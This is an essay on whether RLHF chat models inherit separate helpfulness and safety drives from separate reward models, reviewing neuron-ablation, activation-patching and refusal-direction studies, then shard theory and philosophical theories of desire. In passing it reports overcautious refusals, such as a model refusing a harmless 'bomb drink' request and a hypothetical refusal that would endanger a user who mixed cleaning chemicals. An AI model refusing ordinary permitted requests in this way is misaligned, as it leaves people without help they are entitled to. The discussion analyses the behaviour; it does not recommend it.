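To find the neurons associated with an objective, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged each neuron's activation over that objective's data and selected the top 10%. They then removed those neurons by setting them to zero. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers conclude that the neurons support their own objective and suppress the other.

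The individual tests suggest a simpler explanation for the second half of that conclusion. The table shows accuracy before and after ablation.

| Test | Harmlessness models | Helpfulness models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts (XSTest) | 98.67% → 71.18% | 11.51% → 27.49% |
| Harmless prompts (XSTest) | 5.76% → 32.83% | 91.36% → 70.12% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 15.85% → 34.33% | 95.61% → 74.03% |
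| Misleading answers (LLMBar Neighbor) | 74.25% → 62.31% | 23.47% → 31.14% |

Every figure moves towards 50%, the score expected from choosing randomly between two responses. These four tests come from RewardBench, which has 17. Across all 17 tests and both kinds of specialist, 33 of the 34 changes are towards 50%. The exception is a shift from 49.4% to 50.9%.

A damaged scorer would produce this pattern without any suppression. If ablation weakens the model's preferences, accuracy falls where the model was usually right and rises where it was usually wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that scores bunched more closely around zero after ablation, as this explanation predicts. It also accounts for a result they describe as an outlier. Ablating the mixed models' neurons reduced accuracy on most refusal tests but raised it on Do Not Answer, where the models had started at 31%.

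The ablations show that the selected neurons matter, because removing random neurons had less effect. But the model was trained on only one objective, so the ablations can't show whether a model trained on two would have separate parts for each.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova measured the overlap between the sets of neurons found in the two specialists by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was about 50%, against 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. This baseline is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in certain layers. Two random tenths of a whole network would overlap by only about 5%. Tanwar and Atanasova then removed three groups of neurons from the mixed models.

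| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.04% | 50.47% |
| Shared by both objectives | −10.00 points | −4.40 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.18 points | −0.76 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.00 points | −0.83 points |

Removing the neurons tied to only one objective did very little, while removing the shared ones damaged both kinds of performance, which is the reverse of a double dissociation. By the opening section's test for mechanistic inheritance, these neuron groups are not evidence of separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

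The selection method may have produced some of this result. A neuron that is very active on almost any English text will rank highly for both objectives, and removing it will hurt performance on almost any task. The random baseline controls for each neuron's layer but not for its general activity. A better control would be to remove the neurons most active on unrelated text, such as encyclopaedia articles, and compare the effects. Both specialists also started from the same pretrained model, so they could share neurons that neither objective had changed much.

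In their last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons do the same job for both objectives. They patched activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy moved in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, shared neurons averaged −0.500, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, shared neurons averaged −0.039, compared with 0.088 for random neurons. So the objectives pushed the shared neurons in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but on helpfulness tasks the two specialists' effects agreed about as often as they disagreed.

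Opposing effects on harmlessness tasks are not very surprising, because one specialist nearly always preferred refusals there and the other nearly always preferred answers. Any influential activity transferred from the two specialists would probably push the mixed model in opposite directions.

Shared neurons also don't rule out separate components. In the shared version of the two-cue policy, b and w both act on the comply-logit, and on harmful prompts b raises it while w lowers it. An experimenter who recorded only that logit would find two opposing influences on one unit and might conclude that the objectives were entangled, although each has its own parameter. To detect the separation, the experimenter would have to trace the influences back to where they enter the logit, or look for separate directions across the same neurons, as Saha and colleagues did with recurrent networks.

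### Safety and helpfulness neurons in policies

Similar results exist for policies. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations. They then made a more harmless version of each model with direct preference optimisation, the method in Plaut's experiments, and compared neuron activity between the two versions. They selected the 20,000 neurons whose activity had changed most, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total. Copying those neurons' activity from the more harmless version into the earlier one recovered over 90% of the safety improvement, while copying the activity of random neurons had no effect. Five runs with different seeds found sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

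Chen and colleagues also trained a separate helpful version. The helpful and harmless versions shared about 15,000 of their most changed neurons. The table shows the effect of copying the activity of these shared neurons from one version into the other. Each cell gives the change in harm, scored by Safe RLHF's cost model, followed by the change in helpfulness, scored by a reward model.

| Model | Harmless version with helpful activity | Helpful version with harmless activity |
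|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.7 / +9.3 | −12.9 / −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.4 / +7.3 | −11.9 / −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.8 / +2.1 | −8.3 / −2.9 |

Activity from the helpful version made the harmless version more helpful and more harmful in all three models, and activity from the harmless version had the opposite effects. The two kinds of training therefore changed many of the same neurons in different ways. This is better evidence about policies than the reward-model study, but each policy was trained on only one objective, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on both would use these neurons. Such a policy could use one pattern of activity for prompts about recipes and another for prompts about poisons, in which case the objectives would share neurons without competing on most prompts.

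The training method also favoured overlap. Chen and colleagues trained a multiplier for each activation and left the original weights unchanged, so training could turn existing neurons up or down but not build new ones. They conclude that safety neurons already exist in pretrained models, which is plausible, but the second stage could only use existing neurons. They acknowledge that ordinary training, which changes all the weights, might have a different effect.

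### Recognising harm and refusing

There is clearer evidence for a different kind of separation, between how models represent harmfulness and refusal. Earlier studies found that a single direction in activation space can largely control whether a chat model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether that direction also represents harm. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the response begins.

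Models refuse most harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal are usually hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the models' mistakes. They calculated the average activations for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the mistakes resembled more. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests resembled the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests resembled the answered harmless ones. At the end of the formatting tokens, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, this grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

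The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). Steering harmless requests along either direction could cause refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

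To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". More perceived harm should then produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, Qwen2 began to switch from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The other models gave similar results. This is good causal evidence that the directions do different things, because if they had the same effect, both would have moved the answers the same way.

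The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A network could therefore have several representations of harm that lead to the same refusal response.

Zhao and colleagues then used the activations at the end of the request to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on prompts the chat model had handled wrongly.

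| Model | Harmless prompts it refused | Harmful prompts it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

When the models refused harmless prompts, a classifier applied to their activations usually still labeled the prompts harmless, which suggests that something other than perceived harm triggered the refusals. When the models accepted harmful prompts, the classifier labeled nearly all of them harmful in Llama 2 but only a little more than half in the other two models, so a failure to represent the harm may explain many of those two models' mistakes.

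Zhao and colleagues present their results as an existence proof, not as a full account of how models encode harm. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models might be organised differently.

### Why separability does not imply inheritance

Harmfulness and refusal are two stages of one decision, whereas helpfulness and safety are two influences on it, so harmfulness is not the same thing as the safety component. In the two-cue example, harmfulness corresponds to the input z and refusal to a low comply-logit. Both versions of the policy represent z separately from the comply-logit, even though one has no parameter for safety. Zhao and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with either version.

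A safety component has to include an influence on the network's choices, because a network can represent harm without the representation affecting what it does. For example, a network trained only to sort documents by topic might well separate instructions for making weapons from cake recipes, but it would have no tendency to refuse either. In the two-cue policy, setting w to zero leaves z intact but removes its influence on the response.

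Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real model. After they fine-tuned it to accept harmful requests, its activations still represented new harmful requests as harmful almost as strongly as before, even though the model now complied with them. If the representation of harm can survive after it stops influencing refusal, then finding it in a policy is weak evidence that the safety reward had a lasting effect.

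The representation may also have formed before training on the safety reward. Pretraining data contains many descriptions of crimes, accidents and poisons, and a model can predict such text more easily if it distinguishes dangerous activities from ordinary ones. Supervised fine-tuning then often adds examples of refusals, as it did for Llama 2-Chat. Either stage could produce the separation that Zhao and colleagues found. They leave it to future work to track the harmfulness representation through supervised and reinforcement training.

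### Models before and after training

Comparisons of the same model at different stages would help if they isolated reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with versions that had been trained further. The direction that separates true statements from false ones barely changed. A probe trained on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy on the final chat model's activations, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the chat model itself. However, the pretrained model's refusal direction had very little similarity to those of the later models.

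These results suggest that later training created or changed the mechanism for refusal but kept the representation of truth. They don't show which training stage was responsible. The version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning came from the Tülu project and the final chat model came from Meta, so the two differ in their supervised data as well as in whether they had preference training.

Part of the refusal direction could come from supervised examples of refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured how training a small chat model, OLMo 2 1B, on the first token of a refusal would change its activations on harmful prompts. These changes partly matched the model's refusal direction. This kind of training imitates examples and uses no reward, so a refusal direction in a finished policy is weak evidence that the safety reward had an effect. However,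 the match was only partial, and one small model can't establish what happens in general.

Two policies can also behave alike when reward training starts and still respond differently to it because of their pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the versions were within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction-following. The same preference training then made their refusal rates diverge, and the differences between versions became much clearer statistically (the F statistic rose from 3.3 to 16.4). Researchers comparing a policy trained on a summed reward with one trained on a gated reward could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the reward if the two policies came from different pretrained models.

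### A controlled comparison

To find out what the reward contributes, researchers would need to train several policies, changing only the reward. The pretrained model, supervised fine-tuning, prompts, KL penalty and number of updates would stay the same.

| Reward | What the policy would show |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | How much separation earlier training produced |
| Helpfulness only | The internal changes that helpfulness causes alone |
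| Safety only | The internal changes that safety causes alone |
| Sum of the two | Whether both sets of changes appear together |
| Gate between the two | Whether switching divides the policy more sharply by type of prompt |
| A single mixed reward model | Whether the number of reward models matters |

The single reward model should learn to reproduce the totals of the sum. If it reproduced them perfectly, the two policies should differ only by chance. If the policies consistently differed in organisation, errors in the reward model's copy of the sum would be the likely cause. The researchers could add a reward model trained on mixed preferences, like those of Tanwar and Atanasova, to see whether interference inside the reward model carries over to the policy.

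The researchers would then take the same internal measurements of every policy. They would look for helpfulness and harm directions in the starting model and test whether those directions had the same effects in each trained policy. They would also search each trained policy for new directions that training might have created. They would then suppress whatever part seemed to carry the safety reward and measure refusals of dangerous requests, the quality of ordinary answers, and whether willingness to comply with dangerous requests rose to the ordinary level or only to the starting model's level. The last measurement distinguishes the shared and separate versions of the two-cue policy.

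The two policies that were each trained on one reward allow a more specific test. Researchers could record how safety training alone and helpfulness training alone change the starting model's activations, then remove each set of changes separately from the policy trained on the summed reward. If removing the safety changes eliminated the refusals that policy had gained but not its gains in helpfulness, and removing the helpfulness changes did the reverse, the policy would contain recognisable versions of both components. If each removal damaged both gains, the two rewards would have become entangled, even though each was identifiable when trained alone.

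Some outcomes would count against inheritance. If the starting model had the same separation as every trained policy, the reward would not have produced it. If the sum and the single reward model gave equally separate parts, the separation would come from the features that affect the total, as the defenders of sub-policies argue, not from the use of two reward models. A sharper division under the gate than under the sum would show that the combination rule affects the policy's organisation as well as its behaviour. That comparison would need checkpoints with similar refusal rates and helpfulness, because a policy may look more divided simply because it has changed more overall.

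Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment by training helpful and harmless policies from the same starting model, but they did not compare these with a policy trained on both objectives. Their method of finding neurons gave almost the same results for every seed, so it should be reliable enough to compare policies trained on different rewards. The whole experiment is also worth repeating from a starting model whose supervised examples contained no refusals, to measure how much those examples contribute. With three seeds, five rewards and two starting models, it would take 30 training runs.

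## Whether an inherited component counts as a drive

Suppose the controlled comparison favoured inheritance, and removing one set of internal changes eliminated the refusals a policy had gained but left its gains in helpfulness intact. That would be good evidence of mechanistic inheritance. It would not show that the safety part is a drive, because the spam filter's separate parts for links and capital letters could pass the same kind of test without being drives.

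### Four conditions

"Drive" has no agreed technical meaning, so any list of conditions for a drive is partly a choice. These four conditions rule out most sub-policies that nobody would call drives.

A drive should operate across contexts. A component that causes refusals only when someone asks about nerve agents is a rule about one topic. The case for calling a component a drive is stronger if it also affects answers about medicines, ladders and stolen passwords.

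A drive should also respond to information about its object. For a safety drive, the object would be harm. The drive's influence should grow when a prompt reveals that a harmless-looking plan would poison someone, and shrink when an alarming phrase turns out to be the name of a cocktail. The spam filter fails this condition if a link raises its score by the same amount whether or not the link is dangerous.

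A drive should be able to compete with another drive for the same action. When someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, there is a reason to answer and a reason to be careful, and both should affect the response. A drive needs only the capacity to compete, since it can exist when nothing opposes it.

Finally, it should be possible to change a drive without changing the policy's other parts. In the shared version of the two-cue policy, an experimenter can set w to any value without altering b. Further training on harmful prompts changes both, so a part can meet this condition under direct intervention but fail it under training.

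The four conditions may be too weak, even together. A heating controller that adds a score for warmth to a score for saving money can meet all of them. Both scores affect every decision about the boiler and respond to the temperature and the price of gas. They conflict on cold days, and the owner can change the weight of either one. Few people would say the controller has drives in the way a person has hunger and curiosity. A stricter definition of "drive" needs a theory of what else a drive requires.

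### Shard theory

Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is an attempt to explain how reinforcement could produce several drives in one network. A shard is a computation, strengthened by past reinforcement, that becomes active in certain contexts and influences decisions there.

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes how a drive might form in a baby. The baby happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue, and the sugar triggers an innate reward circuit. The circuit can't identify which computation led to the sugar, so it might strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds. Most of that activity was irrelevant and won't reliably lead to sugar again, but a computation that makes him reach for bright red discs often will, so it becomes stronger over time. It can then link up with other computations, such as one that makes him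 cry until an adult brings a lollipop within reach. The baby ends up seeking lollipops, without necessarily having the activity of his reward circuit as a goal.

The policy update in RLHF could work similarly, strengthening parts of the network that produce useful detail on recipe prompts and parts that produce refusals on prompts about poisons. If shard theory is right, several influences can grow even though A is a single number.

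The theory gives much less support to the idea that each shard corresponds to one reward model. Udell predicts that simple learners acquire many proxies for reward, which are features they can represent and that tend to accompany reward during training. One safety score could therefore produce a dozen shards, including one for weapons, one for medical advice and one for words common in attacks. The policy would then have several safety-related influences but no single part that corresponds to the safety reward.

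Many shards would also fall well short of being drives. The simplest is a fixed sequence of behaviour that a particular input triggers, and Udell expects accidental reinforcement to leave behind something like tics. Large shards are supposed to be far more capable. In one of his examples, someone turns down a prestigious law school because it would strengthen an egotistical streak they dislike. Udell explains this as the person's other shards acting together to keep the egotistical one from growing. A shard like that would easily meet all four conditions, but it is very different from a tendency to refuse questions about bombs.

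Shard theory's two main rivals predict different results when someone rewords a request without changing the harm it could do.

| View of the agent | What the agent consists of | Expected effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | A single ranking of outcomes and a way of finding the best one | None |
| Subagents | Several agents, each with its own goal and plans | Little, if every subagent stays active |
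| Shards | Influences that depend on context, many of them too simple to plan | Possibly large, because different shards become active |

Human behaviour often looks more like the last row. Udell describes people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A single stable ranking of outcomes doesn't explain this well, but a shard that stays inactive until alcohol is nearby does. But some versions of the subagent view also let subagents be inactive most of the time, so they predict much the same behaviour. The test is even harder to apply to a language model, because suspicious wording is evidence about the user's intent, and even a perfect utility maximiser should take that evidence into account.

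Critics objected in 2022 that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, so almost any trained behaviour could count as support for it. They also doubted that crude proxies would last, because every proxy leads to mistakes on some tasks, and training on a wide enough range should weaken it in favour of something closer to the reward itself. They further argued that a network doesn't have to contain competing influences on action. It could first classify the situation and then select one action, or it could use one tightly connected circuit for everything. Telling these possibilities apart requires examining a network's internals, and at that time almost nobody had done this for large networks trained with policy gradients. Udell himself thought the programme would probably fail, although he considered its competitors poorly supported too.

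Researchers have since looked inside several chat models, with mixed results for shard theory. Llama 2-Chat represents harmfulness and refusal separately, which fits a network that assesses the situation and then selects an action at least as well as it fits a contest between shards. Helpfulness training and harmlessness training change largely overlapping sets of neurons, which is some evidence against the idea of loosely connected subnetworks. Neither result isolates the effect of a policy gradient.

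### Desire as a disposition to act

Philosophical theories of desire offer several ways to go beyond the four conditions. The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest form, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. This definition is too broad. A woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter, and a chat model that tends to open its answers with "Certainly" would count as desiring to do that.

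A more careful version, which Michael Smith has defended, is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The reference to belief matters for refusals. Suppose a user writes that she has just mixed bleach with another cleaner in a closed bathroom and asks what gas it gives off. A refusal would put her in more danger. If the policy desires to prevent harm and can work out that an answer would help, it should be disposed to answer and tell her to leave the room. If it has only learned to refuse questions about toxic gases, it will refuse. The two-cue policy can't meet this standard in either version, because it can't represent the consequences of its response. Setting w to −3 only gives it a disposition to refuse when harm is present.

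This version still faces counterexamples. A nervous tennis player's belief that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may itself make him serve that way, although he has no desire to lose the point. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people are reluctant to say that Radioman wants the radios on. According to lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare, a definition can also be too broad, because if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, every action has a desire behind it by definition. If we found a safety drive in a policy under such a definition, we would learn only that the policy sometimes refuses.

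Some philosophers define a desire by its function instead of by a disposition. They hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, much as the heart's function is to pump blood. This handles the tennis player, because causing double faults is not the function of his belief. For a trained policy, training could play the role of evolution, since it strengthened refusals on dangerous prompts because they earned reward. It is debatable whether gradient descent can give part of a network a function in the same sense as natural selection can. If it can, the function would depend on how that part came about, so deleting the reward models afterwards would not remove it.

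### Desire as a source of reward

Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) distinguishes three views of what is essential to desire: that it leads to action, that it is a matter of pleasure, and that it opens us to reward-based learning. Schroeder defends the third. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) treats intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to. On this account, to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

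In Pober's account of that learning, the brain estimates how much reward it is receiving and subtracts the amount it had predicted for that moment. A positive difference makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely in future, and a negative difference makes it less likely. The advantage in RLHF has the same form.

Because of this resemblance, Schroeder's theory applies to RLHF more directly than the others do. He wrote in 2004 that to desire something is to be "so organized" that representations of it, when they occur, contribute to reward signals. During training, the helpfulness model's representation of a useful answer and the safety model's representation of a harmless one both contribute to a reward signal. One could argue that the whole training system, made up of the policy, the reward models and the update rule, has a desire for each. Once the developers discard the reward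 models and freeze the policy, there is no reward signal. Oddly, on this theory the policy then has no desires, even though it answers every prompt just as it did at the end of training.

On Schroeder's theory, deleting the two reward model files could remove a desire without changing a single response. This seems strange, but his defenders can reply that the theory is meant to work this way. Pober compares a desire on this account to a light bulb wired to a switch. Flipping the switch is like representing something rewarding, and the light is the learning signal. Discarding the reward models removes the bulb. A person whose reward system stopped working might also carry on with old routines for some time, and we might hesitate to call those routines desires. The drawback is that the theory separates desire from its usual signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it allows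 a creature to desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about. A deployed chat model is the opposite case, because it still shows the behaviour but no longer learns.

Pober's own theory bases desire on the reward a system predicts rather than the reward it receives. In his example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she desired frog legs before the first bite, because her brain was already set up to find them rewarding. On Pober's theory she didn't, because her reward system had not yet predicted that they would be rewarding.

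PPO has a close equivalent of this prediction, a separate estimate of the policy's expected reward, but developers don't need it after training. The policy's probabilities still carry information about the total reward, but nothing in the deployed policy uses that information as a prediction to learn from. Pober's theory therefore probably implies the same answer as Schroeder's.

On holistic theories, a desire needs only enough of the usual features, such as leading to action, bringing pleasure when satisfied, directing attention and making its object seem good. A deployed policy has the first of these, and its attention may work in a comparable way, but whether anything pleases it is very uncertain. Some holistic theorists identify desires with internal states that have enough of the usual causes and effects, which would fit the search for separable parts. Others, following Donald Davidson,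 attribute desires to the whole organism based on how it behaves. On Davidson's approach, a policy could have one desire to help and another to avoid harm without separate parts for them, so motivational inheritance would no longer presuppose mechanistic inheritance. However, that approach makes it hard to claim that each desire came from its own reward, since a policy trained on a single reward model with the same totals would justify the same interpretation.

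### Outweighing and excluding

How the rewards combine also affects how the resulting drives could relate to each other. Under a summed reward, helpfulness can lose to safety and still affect the outcome. The two-cue policy would comply with 5% of harmful requests under the safety reward alone, and with 12% once the helpfulness reward is added. Philosophers usually call one desire stronger than another if a person who could satisfy only one of them would choose it, other things being equal. By that standard, safety is stronger than helpfulness here, but a large enough increase in helpfulness would reverse the order, much as in an ordinary conflict between two wants.

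A gate takes helpfulness out of consideration on some prompts. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described something similar in people and called it an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act for certain other reasons. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. You are a bit tired that day, and a neighbour invites you to brunch. Both are good reasons to skip lunch, and together they might even be better than your reasons for going. But the promise defeats them without having to be stronger, because it is a reason not to act on them.

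Raz's idea matches the gate in one respect, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for a harmful answer on a tagged prompt. But for Raz, excluded reasons keep their force. In another of Heuer's examples, parents promise to choose a school purely for their child's benefit, and the best school turns out to be expensive and far away. They should still choose it, but the fees and the long commute remain real reasons against it, so a sense of conflict lingers. The gated reward instead cancels the reason to help, in Raz's terms, because the best policy for a tagged prompt is the same whether the answer it withholds would have been slightly or extremely useful.

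The gate also excludes more than a promise does. A promise to meet for lunch excludes only reasons for breaking it, so you may still keep the date because you expect to enjoy it. On a tagged prompt, Llama 2's gate excludes the helpfulness score entirely, so a refusal that offers good alternatives can get credit for them only from the safety score. OpenAI's product rule is closer to Raz's account in this respect, because helpfulness still counts in full when the response is safe.

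Urgent reasons outside the excluded set can still override a promise. If an elderly relative suddenly needs help, you may miss a lunch you promised to attend. On a tagged prompt, no other reason can override the safety score, because only that score counts. In an emergency like the bathroom example, the gate can allow an answer only if the safety model already scores it as the safer one.

The reward formula also doesn't determine which kind of relation exists inside the policy. The shared version of the two-cue policy reproduces the gate with b = 1 and w = −4, so the push towards complying remains on harmful prompts, but a stronger push overcomes it. The separate version has no push towards complying on those prompts. The comparison with Raz best fits a third arrangement, in which one part blocks another's influence without pushing the decision itself. Even that arrangement would lack a feature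 important to Raz, which is that a person can recognise and follow an exclusionary reason.

Safe RLHF's multiplier seems at first to be the most drive-like mechanism, because it responds to the policy's average harm much as hunger responds to a lack of food. The comparison is close on Schroeder's account. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he treats the desire for food as a means to satisfying standing desires to keep blood sugar, salt and so on near fixed levels. The reviewer finds this hard to believe, because a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll itself.

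In Safe RLHF, though, the multiplier adjusts the weight on harm only during training, and the finished policy keeps only the resulting balance. A deployed model that gave a hundred harmful answers in a row to separate users would be no more careful with the next one. The multiplier can therefore explain why the policy weighs harm as heavily as it does, but it is not one of the policy's drives.

### Trained habits and single objectives

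A sceptic could accept everything so far and still say that refusal is just a trained habit. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's strongest objection to action-based theories of desire is that habits and intentions also move people to act, so moving someone to act can't be what makes a state a desire. Llama 2-Chat refused requests about a "bomb drink", and Beaver-v1 gave harmful details even while refusing. Both support the sceptic, because one wouldn't expect either from a policy that responds to harm itself.

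However, the difference between habit and desire can be tested. Psychologists do this with animals by making an outcome less valuable. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. If the rat later presses at the same rate, the pressing is a habit. The bathroom example is a test of this kind because it removes the usual benefit of refusing. GPT-5's caution about the neutrally worded pyrotechnics request is only half the evidence needed to show a drive to prevent harm. Such a drive should also lead a model to give alarming information when withholding it would be worse. The same policy could easily have habits for some topics and something closer to a drive for others.

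Another objection is that the policy, though sensitive to harm, does not have two drives. A utility function with a term for helpfulness and a term for safety is still one function, and a policy that maximises it has one objective. Someone who chooses trains by price and speed doesn't necessarily have one drive for cheapness and another for haste. Even shard theory offers some support for this objection. Udell describes shards as terms in a utility function that is too large for a brain to represent whole, and expects an agent whose shards negotiated perfectly to behave roughly as if it were maximising a blend of them.

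The best reply is that having one objective in this sense doesn't rule out having several drives. A person with conflicting wants still ends up doing one thing, and if their choices are consistent, a single function can describe how they trade the wants off. If that showed they had only one drive, no consistent person could have two. A single objective is also too easy to find, because any policy that can produce the same responses as its reference policy maximises the reward β log(π / π_ref) under the KL penalty. By this standard, even a policy whose only peculiarity was a habit of saying "Certainly" would have a single objective.

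Whether an inherited component counts as a drive depends on how the policy produces its choices. The shared and separate versions of the two-cue policy maximised the same total, but the retraining test showed that only the shared version had a general tendency to help that harm could oppose. If every intervention on a real model changed helpfulness and safety together, the sceptic's description of a single objective would be better.
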